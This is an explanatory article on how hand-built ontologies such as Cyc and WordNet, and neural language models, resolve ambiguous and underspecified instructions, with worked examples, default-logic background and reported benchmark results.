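# Hand-built ontologies and learned world models as ways to resolve ambiguous instructions

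## Ambiguous instructions and two ways of representing meaning

An ambiguous instruction has two or more distinct readings, and whoever acts on it has to choose one. People do this easily, usually without noticing. A computer program needs knowledge about words and the world to choose a reading, and artificial intelligence research has produced two ways of representing that knowledge. An ontology is a catalogue of concepts and relations that people write, or at least approve, in a form that a program can reason over. A learned representation is a pattern of activity inside a trained neural network that carries a meaning without anyone having written or labelled it. Both can serve as a world model, which is whatever a system uses to represent how things are and what follows from what.

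Anyone who can read an ontology can dispute its entries, but it contains only what its authors thought to include. A neural network trained on large amounts of text responds to uses of words that no author listed, but it is much harder to find out why it interpreted a word one way rather than another. The instruction "Put the mouse away before the children come in" illustrates both approaches.

### Ambiguity and underspecification

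"Mouse" can mean an animal or a computer device, and the speaker means one of them. "Away" raises a different problem, called underspecification, in which an instruction omits something that somebody must decide before acting. Its meaning here is clear enough, roughly "where the thing belongs", but it doesn't specify whether that place is a drawer, a shelf or a cage.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) makes the same distinction with an example about family. If someone with sisters in New York, Kingston and Toronto says they are going to visit one of their sisters, the listener lacks a detail, but no word in the sentence has two meanings. The entry also describes a test for telling the two cases apart. "That bank isn't a bank" is awkward but can be true, for instance of a riverside, because "bank" can change meaning within the sentence. "She is an aunt but she isn't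 an aunt" is a contradiction whichever side of the family she is on, so "aunt" has one meaning that leaves the side open. "That mouse isn't a mouse" can be true for the same reason as the bank sentence, but "He put it away but he didn't put it away" is a contradiction whether he used the drawer or the shelf.

The test is less dependable where one meaning contains the other, as when "dog" means either the species or only its males. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that linguists have no test that settles every case. This creates a practical difficulty for anyone writing an ontology, who has to decide how many meanings of a word to list when competent speakers may disagree about the number.

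Engineers often use "ambiguous" for both problems. In *Generating machine-executable plans from end-user's natural-language instructions*, Liu and Zhang (2016) worked with an industrial robot that took spoken orders to drill a hole, clean a spot or install a screw. They distinguished variability of wording from what they called abstractness. A robot can't act on "clean the surface", for example, until something supplies the tool (a brush) and the movements (down, sweep, up). Abstractness in this sense is underspecification, which can't be resolved by choosing between word meanings.

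A system resolves ambiguity by choosing the reading the speaker meant from a set of alternatives, and underspecification by adding information the speaker left out. One choice can affect the other. A computer mouse belongs in a drawer and a pet mouse in a cage, so a system that misinterprets "mouse" carries that error into its choice of place. The system can also ask the speaker for clarification, but it has to ask the right question, since the answer to "Where does it go?" may not reveal which mouse the speaker meant.

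### A six-concept ontology

A very small ontology can settle the noun. It needs five concepts for things and one for the action.

| Concept | Is a kind of | Stated at this concept |
|---|---|---|
| PHYSICAL-OBJECT | (top) | a person can move it by hand; it stays where someone puts it |
| ANIMAL | PHYSICAL-OBJECT | it does not stay where someone puts it |
| ARTIFACT | PHYSICAL-OBJECT | people made it |
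| MOUSE-ANIMAL | ANIMAL | (nothing further) |
| MOUSE-DEVICE | ARTIFACT | (nothing further) |
| PUT-AWAY | (action) | its object must be movable by hand, and preferably stays where someone puts it |

Both kinds of mouse get all their properties by inheritance, the rule that a concept takes on the properties of the more general concepts above it unless someone has stated an exception. MOUSE-DEVICE stays put because physical objects do, but MOUSE-ANIMAL moves because ANIMAL, the nearer of the two concepts above it, has an exception. The main attraction of this design is that an author who adds HAMSTER under ANIMAL gets the same behavior without typing it again.

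The program starts by looking up "mouse" in its sense inventory, the fixed list of meanings from which it must choose, and finds two. It applies the requirement that comes with PUT-AWAY. Both candidates pass, since a person can pick up either. With two candidates left, it turns to the preference, which only the device satisfies. At each step the program can print what it looked up and where the value came from:

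```
word "mouse": MOUSE-ANIMAL, MOUSE-DEVICE
required by PUT-AWAY: movable by hand
   MOUSE-ANIMAL   yes   from PHYSICAL-OBJECT
   MOUSE-DEVICE   yes   from PHYSICAL-OBJECT
two candidates left
preferred by PUT-AWAY: stays where put
   MOUSE-ANIMAL   no    from ANIMAL (exception)
   MOUSE-DEVICE   yes   from PHYSICAL-OBJECT
chosen: MOUSE-DEVICE
```

A person who disagrees with the outcome can point to the line that caused it. The program did not take the children into account because the ontology has no concept for them. It would also be hard to say what their arrival implies, since they might frighten a loose pet or break a peripheral. If the family has a pet mouse and it is out on the table, the program chooses the wrong meaning and produces the same printout.

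Working ontologies have the same parts, but many more of them. Cyc, a hand-built store of common-sense knowledge, has a large body of rules as well as concepts. WordNet, a database of English word senses, can supply the candidate meanings.

### Defaults, exceptions and conflicts

The statement that physical objects stay where someone puts them is a default, something to assume until there is reason not to. In the standard example, birds usually fly and Tweety is a bird, so Tweety flies. Anyone who then learns that Tweety is a penguin has good reason to retract that conclusion (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Non-monotonic Logic*). Classical deductive logic does not allow this, because a new premise can add conclusions but never remove one. In *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, Reiter (1979) proposed a logic that treats default conclusions as beliefs that later observations may overturn.

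Reiter and Criscuolo (1980), in *Some Representational Issues in Default Reasoning*, give the general form of such rules. For birds it comes out as

$$\frac{\mathrm{BIRD}(x) : M\,\mathrm{FLY}(x)}{\mathrm{FLY}(x)}$$

The part before the colon, that x is a bird, must already be among the program's beliefs. The part after it, marked with the letter M, is a check that flying is consistent with everything else in the program's beliefs about x. If it is, the program may add the conclusion below the line. Once the program has the firm fact that no penguin flies, adding that Tweety is a penguin makes the check fail, and the rule no longer applies to Tweety.

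Cases are harder when the exception is itself only a default. For example, all Quebecois are Canadians, and Canadians are typically native English speakers, but Quebecois typically are not. Reiter and Criscuolo show that a program using rules in the simple form above can build two incompatible sets of beliefs about the same Quebecois, and nothing in the logic ranks one set over the other. They fix this by writing the exception into the general rule, which then applies to a Canadian only if the program can consistently assume that the person is not Quebecois. This gives the right answer, but somebody has to revise the general rule whenever they think of another exception.

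Semantic networks, which are diagrams of concepts joined by "is a" links, handle exceptions through a concept's position in the diagram, whereas Reiter and Criscuolo write them into the rule. In *A Clash of Intuitions*, a 1987 survey of such systems, Touretzky, Horty and Thomason explain that a claim about a subclass should override a claim about the class above it, because the more specific claim can carry information about exceptional cases. For example, if elephants are gray but royal elephants are not, and Clyde is a royal elephant, then Clyde is not gray.

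Early programs approximated this by following the shortest chain of links, which works on a simple tree. It fails when someone adds a direct link saying that Clyde is an elephant, even though this is true and already follows from the existing links. The route to "gray" through ELEPHANT and the route to "not gray" through ROYAL-ELEPHANT then both have two links, so counting links can't decide between them.

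Specificity cannot resolve a conflict between two classes when neither lies under the other. The well-known example is the Nixon diamond, named for the shape of its diagram. Quakers are typically pacifists, Republicans typically are not, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. (Reiter and Criscuolo used the same pair of rules in 1980 for a man called John, and thought that a program should assume nothing about his pacifism.) Touretzky and colleagues call this an ambiguity, but "conflicting inheritance" is a clearer name here because the question is what follows about one man, not what a word means. Touretzky and colleagues describe two defensible responses. A skeptical reasoner draws no conclusion. A credulous reasoner works out two complete sets of beliefs, one in which Nixon is a pacifist and one in which he is not, and keeps them separate. Shortest-path programs instead pick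 a side arbitrarily or report that Nixon both is and is not a pacifist.

Abstaining can be unsafe because a question left open at one point in the network can lead to a definite answer at the next. Suppose that pacifists are typically anti-military, that football fans typically are not, and that Nixon was a football fan. A simple skeptical program that has drawn no conclusion about whether Nixon was a pacifist has no argument that he was anti-military. The program is left with only the argument from football, so it concludes that he was not anti-military. It gives no warning that this conclusion depends on the question it left open.

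The diagrams also do not settle which conclusion to draw. Reiter and Criscuolo compare the Quaker case with another of the same form: full-time students are typically not employed, adults typically are, and John is an adult full-time student. Most people would assume that John has no job. Touretzky and colleagues use a network from which it seems natural to conclude that a royal elephant from Africa is not gray. They then relabel it so that most men drink beer, chaplains typically do not, and George is a chaplain in the Marines. The links are identical, but the conclusion about George is much less certain because, they suggest, the network leaves out how much beer marines drink. They concluded that there may be no single best method. A later paper, *Making the right exceptions*, by Bastiaanse and Veltman, offers a principled treatment of conflicting defaults in two forms, a logical theory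 and an algorithm for networks, which agree on every argument that both can express. With either form, someone still has to supply the missing fact about marines.

A wind-up toy mouse would cause the same problem in the household, because as a toy it stays where someone puts it, but as a self-propelled machine it does not. The program's preference test would return either no answer or both answers for the mouse, depending on which style of reasoning its designer had chosen.

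### Reading without a list of senses

The missing fact about George is a frequency, and Reiter and Criscuolo deliberately kept frequencies out of their logic. In their example, "Most voters prefer Carter" does not justify assuming that Maureen, a voter, prefers Carter. Neural language models, by contrast, rely only on regularities in how people use words. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers until the model predicts the next piece of text well.

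Such a model has no entry for "mouse" with numbered meanings under it. It starts from a vector, a long list of numbers, which is the same wherever the word occurs. (Models often split rarer words into pieces, which changes nothing important here.) In each of many successive layers, the model then compares the word's vector with those of other words in the text, computes a weight for each according to how well they match, and adds a weighted mixture of information from them:

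$$h'_{\text{mouse}} = h_{\text{mouse}} + \sum_j a_j v_j$$

Here $h_{\text{mouse}}$ is the vector before the step, $v_j$ is what word $j$ contributes, and the weights $a_j$ add up to one. Engineers call this step attention. Another calculation then transforms each vector separately, and the next layer repeats both steps on the results.

As an invented example, suppose vectors have only two coordinates, the first larger for animals and the second larger for devices, and "mouse" starts at (1, 1). The preceding sentence is "The keyboard is already in the drawer". If "keyboard" contributes (0, 2) with a weight of 0.6 and the other words contribute nothing, the new vector for "mouse" is (1, 2.2), which is much larger on the device coordinate. If the sentence were "The cage is open" instead, and "cage" contributed (2, 0) at the same weight, the new vector would be (2.2, 1). A real model uses thousands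 of unlabeled coordinates, and a distinction such as animal versus device is usually spread over many of them.

In most current language models, the vector at each position depends only on the text up to that point. In the bare instruction, the vector for "mouse" can therefore reflect "Put the" but not "children", which comes later. Only vectors at later positions can combine "mouse" with "children", so the model may not resolve the meaning at any single position. If it continues with "in the desk drawer", it has in effect used the device reading. It may also write "Done" without ever having distinguished the two readings.

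The lack of an explicit list of meanings is also a strength of language models. In boxing slang, a mouse is a swelling under the eye. An ontology lacks that meaning until somebody enters it, but a language model trained on enough boxing reports can respond to it sensibly without anyone having planned for it. However, nobody can print out the meanings the model handles and check for missing ones.

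### What an outsider can check

An audit of the catalogue checks which meanings a system can represent at all. This takes a minute for the household ontology, which has two entries under "mouse", neither of which means a boxer's bruise. An audit of the derivation examines the steps by which the system chose one meaning over the others. The trace is printed for this purpose. An audit of the outcome measures, on test cases, how often the system chose the meaning the speaker intended, without examining the mechanism.

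The outcome of a language model's choice can be audited like that of any other system, but the other two audits are difficult. Whoever runs the model can inspect its vectors, but has no guide to what they mean. A user can ask the model to explain its choice and will get a fluent answer, but that answer is also generated text and isn't guaranteed to match the calculation behind the choice.

For a system that must choose from a closed list, the audits of the catalogue and the outcome are connected by simple arithmetic. Coverage is the share of cases in which the intended meaning is among the candidates. Where it is not, every choice is wrong, and those cases add nothing to the score. Hence:

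**overall accuracy = coverage × accuracy when the right meaning is listed**

If the list contains the intended meaning in 90 percent of cases, and the system picks correctly in 95 percent of those, it is right 85.5 percent of the time. Perfect rules would raise that only to 90 percent. Adding meanings to the list raises that limit, but it also gives the system more candidates to confuse, so the 95 percent figure may fall. The equation stops applying once the system can ask a clarifying question, because the speaker's answer may introduce a meaning that isn't on the list.

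### Deleting a sense

Suppose now that the author of the ontology never thought of computers, and remove MOUSE-DEVICE. Everything else stays as it was, including the rules. The same instruction now produces this:

```
word "mouse": MOUSE-ANIMAL
required by PUT-AWAY: movable by hand
   MOUSE-ANIMAL   yes   from PHYSICAL-OBJECT
one candidate left
chosen: MOUSE-ANIMAL
```

Every line of the derivation is correct. The program found all the senses it had, applied the requirement properly and reported where the value came from. It did not apply the preference that had counted against the animal, because there was only one candidate. Someone who audits only the derivation will pass it, and a robot acting on the result will look for a rodent.

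A program's accuracy on cases where the ontology lists the right meaning can be misleading on its own. Suppose people in a laboratory building give this instruction a hundred times, meaning the device in 95 cases and an animal in five. With the full ontology, coverage is 100 percent, and the program always chooses the device, so it is right 95 times. Deleting the device meaning reduces coverage to 5 percent. The program then always chooses the animal, the only meaning left, and is right in all five covered cases. Its accuracy when the right meaning is listed rises from 95 percent to 100 percent, while its overall accuracy falls from 95 percent to 5 percent.

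Auditing the catalogue would reveal the coverage gap if the auditor thought of computers, which the author did not. Auditing the outcome would also reveal it, but only if the people who label the test cases can write down what the speaker meant. If they must choose from the program's own list, they will either label all hundred cases as animals or discard the 95 that fit none of the labels, and the program will get a perfect score either way.

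The designer could have turned the preference into a requirement. The animal would then have failed the requirement, leaving the program with no candidate, and the program could have stopped and asked for clarification. But the same rule would also leave it with no candidate when somebody does want the pet back in its cage.

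## Cyc: choosing word meanings with a hand-built store of common sense

The six concepts in the household example take a few minutes to write down. Cyc is an attempt to write down everything people take for granted about everyday life. It consists of a very large store of hand-written statements in formal logic, together with programs that draw conclusions from them. Douglas Lenat, an American AI researcher, started it in 1984 at a research consortium in Austin, Texas, and later continued it through a company, Cycorp.

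Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) wrote in *CYC* that the large programs of the time failed on problems their builders had not foreseen and took too much labor to build. A medical program, for example, might diagnose measles in a rusty car because its builders had entered reddish spots as a symptom. Lenat and his colleagues planned to fix both weaknesses by entering enough common sense by hand that Cyc could then learn the rest by reading.

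Ambiguity was one of Lenat's main reasons for thinking that a store of common sense had to be built by hand. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, compared "The box is in the pen" with "The pen is in the box". A reader who knows the usual sizes of boxes, writing pens and animal pens can easily tell which kind of pen each sentence means. Lenat held that statistics about which words occur together could not settle such cases, but that a few facts about boxes and pens made them trivial.

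The estimated number of rules Cyc would need rose from one million to two million and then four million. In 1994, an interviewer for WIRED's *CYC-O* asked Lenat why, and he replied, "We drastically underestimated how ambiguous humans are." By 1995 his team had spent about 100 person-years and entered roughly a million statements about 100,000 concepts. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) puts the total at 2,000 person-years and tens of millions of statements. Yuxi Liu's critical history of the project, *Cyc* (2025), puts the cost at $200 million.

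Cycorp's staff found much of this knowledge by looking for ambiguities. According to Lenat and Marcus, they read random pieces of text and stopped wherever the writer had relied on the reader to pick the right meaning. In a sentence about leading a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet", "its" refers to the horse. If "head" is changed to "roof", "its" refers to the barn. A staff member would conclude that horses have heads and barns have roofs, then generalize the first statement as far as possible while keeping it usually true, perhaps to "animals have heads". This procedure collects knowledge needed for disambiguation, but only for the kinds of ambiguity in the sampled texts.

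### How Cyc stores words, concepts and contexts

Cyc has separate relations for two meanings of the English phrase "is a". It uses *isa* when something is a member of a collection and *genls* when one collection is a subset of another. Bill Gates is a member of ComputerScientist, and ComputerScientist is a subset of Person, so Gates is also a member of Person. Two *isa* links do not combine this way. ComputerScientist is a member of PersonTypeByOccupation, a collection of occupations, but Gates is not a member of that collection because he is not an occupation.

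Almost every statement in Cyc holds by default, and authors can add exceptions, and exceptions to those exceptions. When defaults conflict, Cyc collects the arguments for and against each answer and ranks them using further rules, such as placing more specific arguments above more general ones. Cyc uses few numerical probabilities. Lenat explained that it had become unmanageable to have dozens of people invent numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules, so authors instead state that one assertion is less likely than another.

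Each statement also belongs to one or more contexts, which Cyc calls microtheories. "You can usually see people's noses" is true in a context that assumes adequate light, and "You cannot see anything" is true in the context of total darkness. The two statements do not contradict each other because they belong to different contexts. Contexts can inherit from more general ones, as the context for Canadian professional hockey does from the one for hockey. Cyc had about 10,000 named contexts by 2023.

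A separate set of statements links English words to concepts. One links the noun "bat" to Bat-Mammal, and Cyc treats "bat" as ambiguous only if somebody has entered a second link, to Bat-Device. A meaning can therefore be missing either because the concept doesn't exist in Cyc or because the word isn't linked to it. Cycorp's developers acknowledged in 2006 that Cyc did not represent many word senses, especially obscure or field-specific ones. They had aimed to cover common-sense reasoning, which requires some concepts that have no English word.

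Several early Cyc applications left the choice of meaning to the user. Given the word "turkey", they used the membership and subset links to generate a question with three options: the bird, the meat or the country. Because the user knew the intended meaning, they could also tell when it was missing from the list, as it would be for someone using "turkey" to mean a failed play.

### Four kinds of evidence

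Cycorp developed TextLearner, a program meant to acquire knowledge by reading, with funding from the US defense research agency DARPA. TextLearner had to choose word meanings without help, and it combined several kinds of evidence from Cyc to do so.

Cyc's simplest test is the argument constraint, which limits what can fill each position in a relation. "Gates" at the start of "Gates founded Microsoft" could be Bill Gates or the gates in a fence. Cyc's translation programs write out a formal statement for each:

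```
(foundingAgent MicrosoftInc BillGates)
(thereExists ?X (and (isa ?X Gate)
                     (foundingAgent MicrosoftInc ?X)))
```

The second statement means that some gate founded Microsoft. Cyc rejects this statement because the last position in *foundingAgent* must be filled by an agent. The household example uses the same kind of test when it requires an object that a person can move by hand. Neither test can choose between meanings that both pass. In "He spotted the bat", both meanings pass because a person can spot an animal or a club.

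TextLearner can delay choosing the meaning of an ambiguous word. If "Washington" could mean the state, the capital or the first president, the program creates a microtheory for each reading. These sibling microtheories cannot access each other's contents, so the program can work out what would follow from each reading without producing a contradiction. Later paragraphs can change which reading it favors.

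Part of the evidence comes from how close concepts are in the ontology. A very broad shared collection is weak evidence, because almost any two people or objects have one in common. TextLearner therefore looks for the narrowest collections that contain a concept. For Gates, these include ComputerScientist but not Person, because Person contains ComputerScientist. The program can also restrict the search to collections of a certain type, such as occupations. An article that mentions a teacher and a principal then supports "coach" as a person who trains a team, but not as a class of travel.

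Nearness can also be one-way. Cyc has a statement that fire trucks are typically red, so a mention of a fire truck makes "red" more likely to mean the color. The reverse does not hold, because red things are rarely fire trucks. The reward is largest when the two words are in the same sentence and shrinks as they get farther apart.

TextLearner's developers thought their use of semantic contribution was new. Semantic contribution is whether a meaning helps to build an interpretation of the larger phrase. "Book" can mean a work or a physical copy, but in "worn book" it must mean the copy, because only the copy can show wear. The phrase also rules out two meanings of "worn", the one that applies to clothes and the one that means tired. The developers admitted that this method fails with metaphors such as "a worn idea".

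The same principle applies to whole sentences. Wikipedia's article on Angola begins by saying that it is a country in southwestern Africa, but "Angola" is also the name of a prison in Louisiana. Cyc can prove from its existing statements that Angola is a country, and TextLearner counts this heavily in favor of that reading. Because the test favors readings that agree with the store, it helps less with sentences that report something new, which a program that learns by reading most needs to understand.

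One kind of evidence can correct another. In "Their albums broke many sales records", nearness to "albums" wrongly favors the musical meaning of "records", while the phrase "sales records" favors the correct meaning, "best results so far". The program's choice depends on how much weight each kind of evidence has, and the developers intended the program to adjust those weights by trial on text with known answers. A printout could list every fact that counted for a meaning, but the weights would still need separate justification.

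### The test on four Wikipedia articles

In 2006 the developers reported a test on the articles about Angola, backgammon, biology and Thomas Jefferson, totaling 13,535 words. They chose unrelated topics so that unusually good or bad coverage of one subject would not distort the result. People judged which concept each ambiguous term referred to and whether that concept was among Cyc's candidates.

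| Article | Ambiguous terms | Right concept listed | Correct when listed | Correct overall (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angola | 277 | 82.67% | 53.64% | 44% |
| Backgammon | 767 | 61.80% | 53.80% | 33% |
| Biology | 380 | 79.21% | 68.85% | 55% |
| Thomas Jefferson | 672 | 73.66% | 53.23% | 39% |
| All four | 2,096 | 71.52% | 56.61% | 40% |

The right concept was among the candidates for 1,499 of the 2,096 terms. For those terms, TextLearner chose correctly 56.61 percent of the time, compared with 33.49 percent for random choice. The developers described this as 69 percent better than chance, a relative gain equal to 23 percentage points. The right concept ranked 1.61 on average in a list of about three, where a random order would put it at 2. So the ontology provided useful evidence.

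Chance is a weak baseline, however, because always picking a word's most common meaning usually works much better than picking at random. The developers did not report a comparison with that method.

They also left the other 597 terms out of the success rate. The last column of the table includes them by multiplying coverage by accuracy on the covered terms, using the formula introduced with the household ontology. The overall figure of about 40 percent is therefore calculated from the published results, and the developers did not report it. Their own figure measures only how well the program chooses when it has a chance to be right, which is reasonable for research on methods of choosing. A person using TextLearner to read an article would have seen a success rate closer to 40 percent.

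The developers explained that they made the exclusion because Cyc often lacked the right sense and so could not choose it, "while evidence nevertheless suggests a preference". In those cases, the program still found evidence favoring one of the wrong senses.

Backgammon, where coverage was lowest, shows how this could happen. In backgammon, the bar is the ridge down the middle of the board, where a piece waits after an opponent hits it. Suppose, hypothetically, that Cyc listed only a drinking place and a metal rod under "bar". From "the piece is on the bar", TextLearner could infer that a solid object can support a piece and count this in favor of the rod. Each step is sound, as it was in the household ontology that lacked a computer mouse, but the wrong meaning gains support because different meanings of a word often resemble each other, and this one resembles the missing meaning.

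A program could avoid wrong choices by asking the user when the best candidate has little support. This would work if wrong candidates reliably had weaker support when the right one was missing. The developers did not report how strong the misleading preferences were, so the test does not show whether this condition holds.

The published figures allow a rough comparison of two ways to improve TextLearner, by making it choose better among Cyc's listed meanings or by adding the missing ones. Assuming the program chose a candidate every time, it made about 650 mistakes on terms whose right meaning Cyc listed and 597 on terms whose right meaning it did not. Better choices could have corrected only the first group, raising overall accuracy to at most 71.52 percent. Adding every missing meaning would have raised it to at most 56.61 percent if the program chose as well as before, and probably less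 with longer lists of candidates.

### Traceable reasoning and the step before it

In later years, the main argument for Cyc was that people could trace its reasoning, rather than that it was accurate. In their 2023 paper, Lenat and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, argued that where errors have serious consequences, anyone should be able to question an AI system's conclusions by repeatedly asking "why?" until the answers reach basic assumptions, each with a known source. They wrote that Cyc could already provide this because its reasoner records every step and the origin of every fact and rule in it.

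In the worked example, a person sees their daughter take her first step, and Cyc has to work out whether the person is smiling. It assumes the person is not smiling and looks for a contradiction. A daughter is her parent's child, and people love their children. A first step is a significant accomplishment, and an accomplishment by someone you love makes you happy. Happy people smile, which contradicts the assumption.

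Every inference in this chain is valid, but the premises are only usually true. Lenat and Marcus therefore call the result a strong argument and warn that a long chain can lead to an error. If six independent premises are each true 95 percent of the time, all six are true only about 74 percent of the time. The trace lets a critic identify which premise fails, for instance because this parent rarely smiles.

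But the example begins with a situation that somebody has already translated into logic. "Take her first step" was translated as a walking event with no earlier walking event before it, although a first step can also be the first stage of a plan. A trace that begins after this translation does not show why one reading was better than the other. When an instruction is ambiguous, the choice between readings is the part of the derivation that most needs checking.

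Lenat and Marcus acknowledged that Cyc's store of common sense was often not deep and broad enough, and that Cyc understood English much less well than chatbots did. They therefore proposed a hybrid in which language models would suggest new statements for Cyc and translate English into its logic, and Cyc would check the models' claims, extend them by inference and supply explanations.

They had tried the translation step with GPT-3, a language model from 2020, using a question about whether "you" had touched a blue object in the capital of France on a certain date. The translation looked plausible at first, but it had the date touching the object and left out "you". Later models write formal languages far more reliably, so this example is weak evidence of how often such errors occur now, but it illustrates the kind of error the hybrid has to catch.

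Cyc's argument constraints could probably reject a translation in which a date touches something, but not a well-formed translation that uses the wrong meaning, such as one that wrongly takes the bat in "He spotted the bat" to be an animal. Lenat and Marcus suggested that Cyc should also check whether it can already prove or disprove each translated sentence. This would help with claims about the world, but much less with instructions, which are neither true nor false.

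The best defense of the trace is that it can show how Cyc interpreted the request. Cyc has templates that turn its logic back into passable English, and a user who reads the restated request may notice that it is wrong. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) described a suitable use. Lucid, a company that sold applications of Cyc, was working with the Cleveland Clinic on software to find patients for clinical studies. Doctors could type "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window", which refers to an operation on the sac around the heart, and the software was meant to explain why it selected each patient. A doctor who meant infections soon after the operation would have to read those explanations to see whether Cyc had counted infections at any later time.

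The proposed hybrid also depended on Cyc, which few people could use. In *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning*, Tudor, Zeng and colleagues (2025) accept much of Lenat and Marcus's case but object that Cyc is proprietary and complicated, with more than 1,100 specialized reasoning programs, and that its combination with language models remained only an idea. They offer s(CASP) instead, an open-source logic system that works backward from a question to find an answer and keeps the successful derivation as its explanation. Chatbot developers have already paired it with language models that translate between English and logic. Its reasoning is easier to inspect than Cyc's, but a language model still chooses the meaning when it translates the English.

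### A failed project and a proposal for a successor

Liu judges that Cyc as a whole failed. Lenat repeatedly predicted that Cyc would soon have enough hand-entered knowledge to learn by itself, and in 1995 he had very high hopes for the next ten years, but Cyc never reached that point. Liu found no public benchmark on which Cyc had performed and no evidence that its common sense gave Cycorp a commercial advantage. The known commercial uses relied on methods that other companies also sold. TextLearner's results fit this history, since it misidentified three in five ambiguous terms and so couldn't safely add what it read to its own knowledge base.

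Part of Liu's argument rests on a lack of evidence, which Cycorp's secrecy would produce whether or not Cyc worked well. Ken Forbus, a Northwestern University researcher who has used Cyc's representations for decades, takes a more favorable view. In an email quoted in Marcus's *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, he credits Cyc with the first demonstration that symbolic reasoning can scale to a significant portion of common sense, and ranks it as the most expressive knowledge base. His claim is about what Cyc can represent. A system can represent subtle distinctions and still pick the wrong meaning of "record", so his claim could be true without making the 2006 figures any better.

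Secrecy does more direct damage to the argument from transparency. Cyc's catalogue is readable in principle, but an outsider who wants to know which meanings of "bar" it contains can't look them up. Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025), in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, note that OpenCyc, the open version, gives access to only a small fraction of the store. (The AI alignment researcher Steven Byrnes has proposed opening Cyc for use in interpreting neural networks.)

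Their proposal came out of a 2025 workshop of more than 50 researchers, including Forbus. They credit neural networks with much of the progress on tasks that Cyc was supposed to help with, including machine translation and language understanding. This progress is strong evidence against Lenat's 1995 claim that statistics could not determine which meaning of "pen" is intended. They say neural networks still lack knowledge that people can inspect and verify, since a language model's knowledge is mostly implicit and nobody can guarantee when the model will use it.

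Chaudhri and colleagues want an open collection of knowledge modules that many groups can write and reuse. Each piece of knowledge would come with its source and the contexts in which it applies, much as statements in Cyc belong to microtheories. They would put less effort into agreeing on an ideal representation and more into making different representations work together. The plan addresses Cyc's isolation more directly than its problems with ambiguity. They cite "the bottle contains wine" and "the wine contains alcohol" as an open challenge. People use context to see that "contains" means something different in each sentence, but the general theories of space and matter that the collection would build on have no comparable way to use context.

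Chaudhri and colleagues suggest using language models for much of the work that took Cycorp's staff decades. The models would write out what they have learned, interview experts and turn documents into logic, and people would review the results. A reviewer can tell whether a proposed entry for "bar" is accurate, but is less likely to notice that the backgammon meaning is missing. Having a language model collect uses of the word that fit none of the existing entries would be more useful for finding missing meanings.

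## WordNet: a fixed list of word senses, and language models that choose from it

WordNet is a catalogue of English words and their meanings that the psychologist George Miller and his colleagues started building at Princeton University in the mid-1980s. The whole database is free to download, so anyone can look up its meanings of "bar" in a few seconds, whereas nobody outside Cycorp can look up the ones in Cyc. WordNet has almost nothing about how things behave, so a program that uses it needs another source of knowledge to choose between those meanings. That source is now usually a neural network, and researchers have measured in some detail how well the combination works.

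### Synsets and the task of choosing one

WordNet's basic unit is the synset, a set of words that can express the same concept. Each synset has a short definition and often a few example sentences. A word with several meanings belongs to several synsets. The noun "mouse" is in four: the rodent, the computer device, a timid person, and a bruise around the eye (also "shiner" or "black eye"). WordNet includes this last sense, the boxing one missing from the household ontology, because a lexicographer entered it.

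"Is a kind of" links arrange the noun synsets in a hierarchy, which researchers have since looked for inside neural networks. The rodent sits under mammals and animals, and the computer mouse under electronic devices and artifacts. The household ontology has similar links, but WordNet has far fewer facts to inherit through them. It has nothing like the household ontology's statement that animals do not stay where people put them, so a program can learn from WordNet that a mouse is an animal, but not why that matters to someone tidying a room.

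In word sense disambiguation, a system receives a sentence with one word marked and must choose one of the senses that WordNet lists for that word. The standard English test combines five older ones and has 7,253 marked words, each labeled by a human annotator with a correct sense. Always picking a word's most common sense gives the right answer for about 65 percent of the marked words.

For years, the best specialized systems scored between 79 and 83 percent. These were neural networks trained on text with hand-labeled senses, usually along with WordNet's definitions. Their scores were so close that the networks' design seemed to limit performance. GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model from 2024, scored about 83 percent on a corrected version of the test without this specialized training.

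### Errors in the answer key

Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, argue that much of the remaining error was in the labels. They started from 4,917 test items that other researchers had corrected in 2022. Eight variants of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered every item, and the 363 items whose labels were disputed by at least six variants went to human review. Three professional lexicographers then chose a sense for each of these items without seeing the existing label or each other's choices. If at least two agreed, their choice became the label. They did so on 307 items, 211 of which received a new label, and Philippov and colleagues removed the other 56.

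Some of the old labels were plainly wrong. In a sentence about American companies winning stakes in two of ten auctioned "fields", the label was the sense meaning a piece of cleared land. All three lexicographers chose the sense that covers oil fields.

Philippov and colleagues tested 57 language models on the corrected items. In the main version of the test, a model received the sentence with some of the surrounding text and a numbered list of WordNet's senses for the target word, and had to return one number. GPT-5.5 did best with 95.6 percent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 95.2 percent, with another Claude model answering the 297 items that Fable 5's safety filter blocked, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.9 percent. The differences between these three are too small to be statistically reliable. Some small models did far worse. Llama 3.1 8B scored 58.8 percent, below the 61.6 percent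 from always choosing each word's most frequent sense.

The table shows how much the labels matter. Each row scores one system's unchanged answers to the same 4,861 items.

| System | Original labels | 2022 corrections | 2026 corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 91.8% | 95.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.6% | 91.9% | 95.2% |
| ConSeC, a specialized system from 2021 | 81.8% | 84.2% | 84.9% |
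| Most common sense | 58.9% | 61.3% | 61.6% |

The last column deserves some caution because GPT-5.5 chose which items the lexicographers reviewed, so a label could change only where that model disputed it. The review screen also highlighted the senses that earlier annotators and the models had found plausible. The lexicographers were instructed not to treat these as hints, but nobody measured whether they followed that instruction. Claude Fable 5 came out after the selection and gained almost as much from the new labels as GPT-5.5, so the corrections don't favor only one company's model. They could still favor mistakes that all large language models share.

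The 2022 corrections are older than all these models and do not have this problem. On those labels, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 92.1 percent and the best specialized system scored 86.1 percent. The general-purpose models' lead therefore doesn't depend on the new corrections, although its exact size does.

The models scored highly because they chose senses by meaning, not because the prompt listed each word's most common sense first. When Philippov and colleagues shuffled the senses, the accuracy of always choosing the first one fell from 61.6 to 25.2 percent, while the scores of five leading models fell by an average of only 0.23 points.

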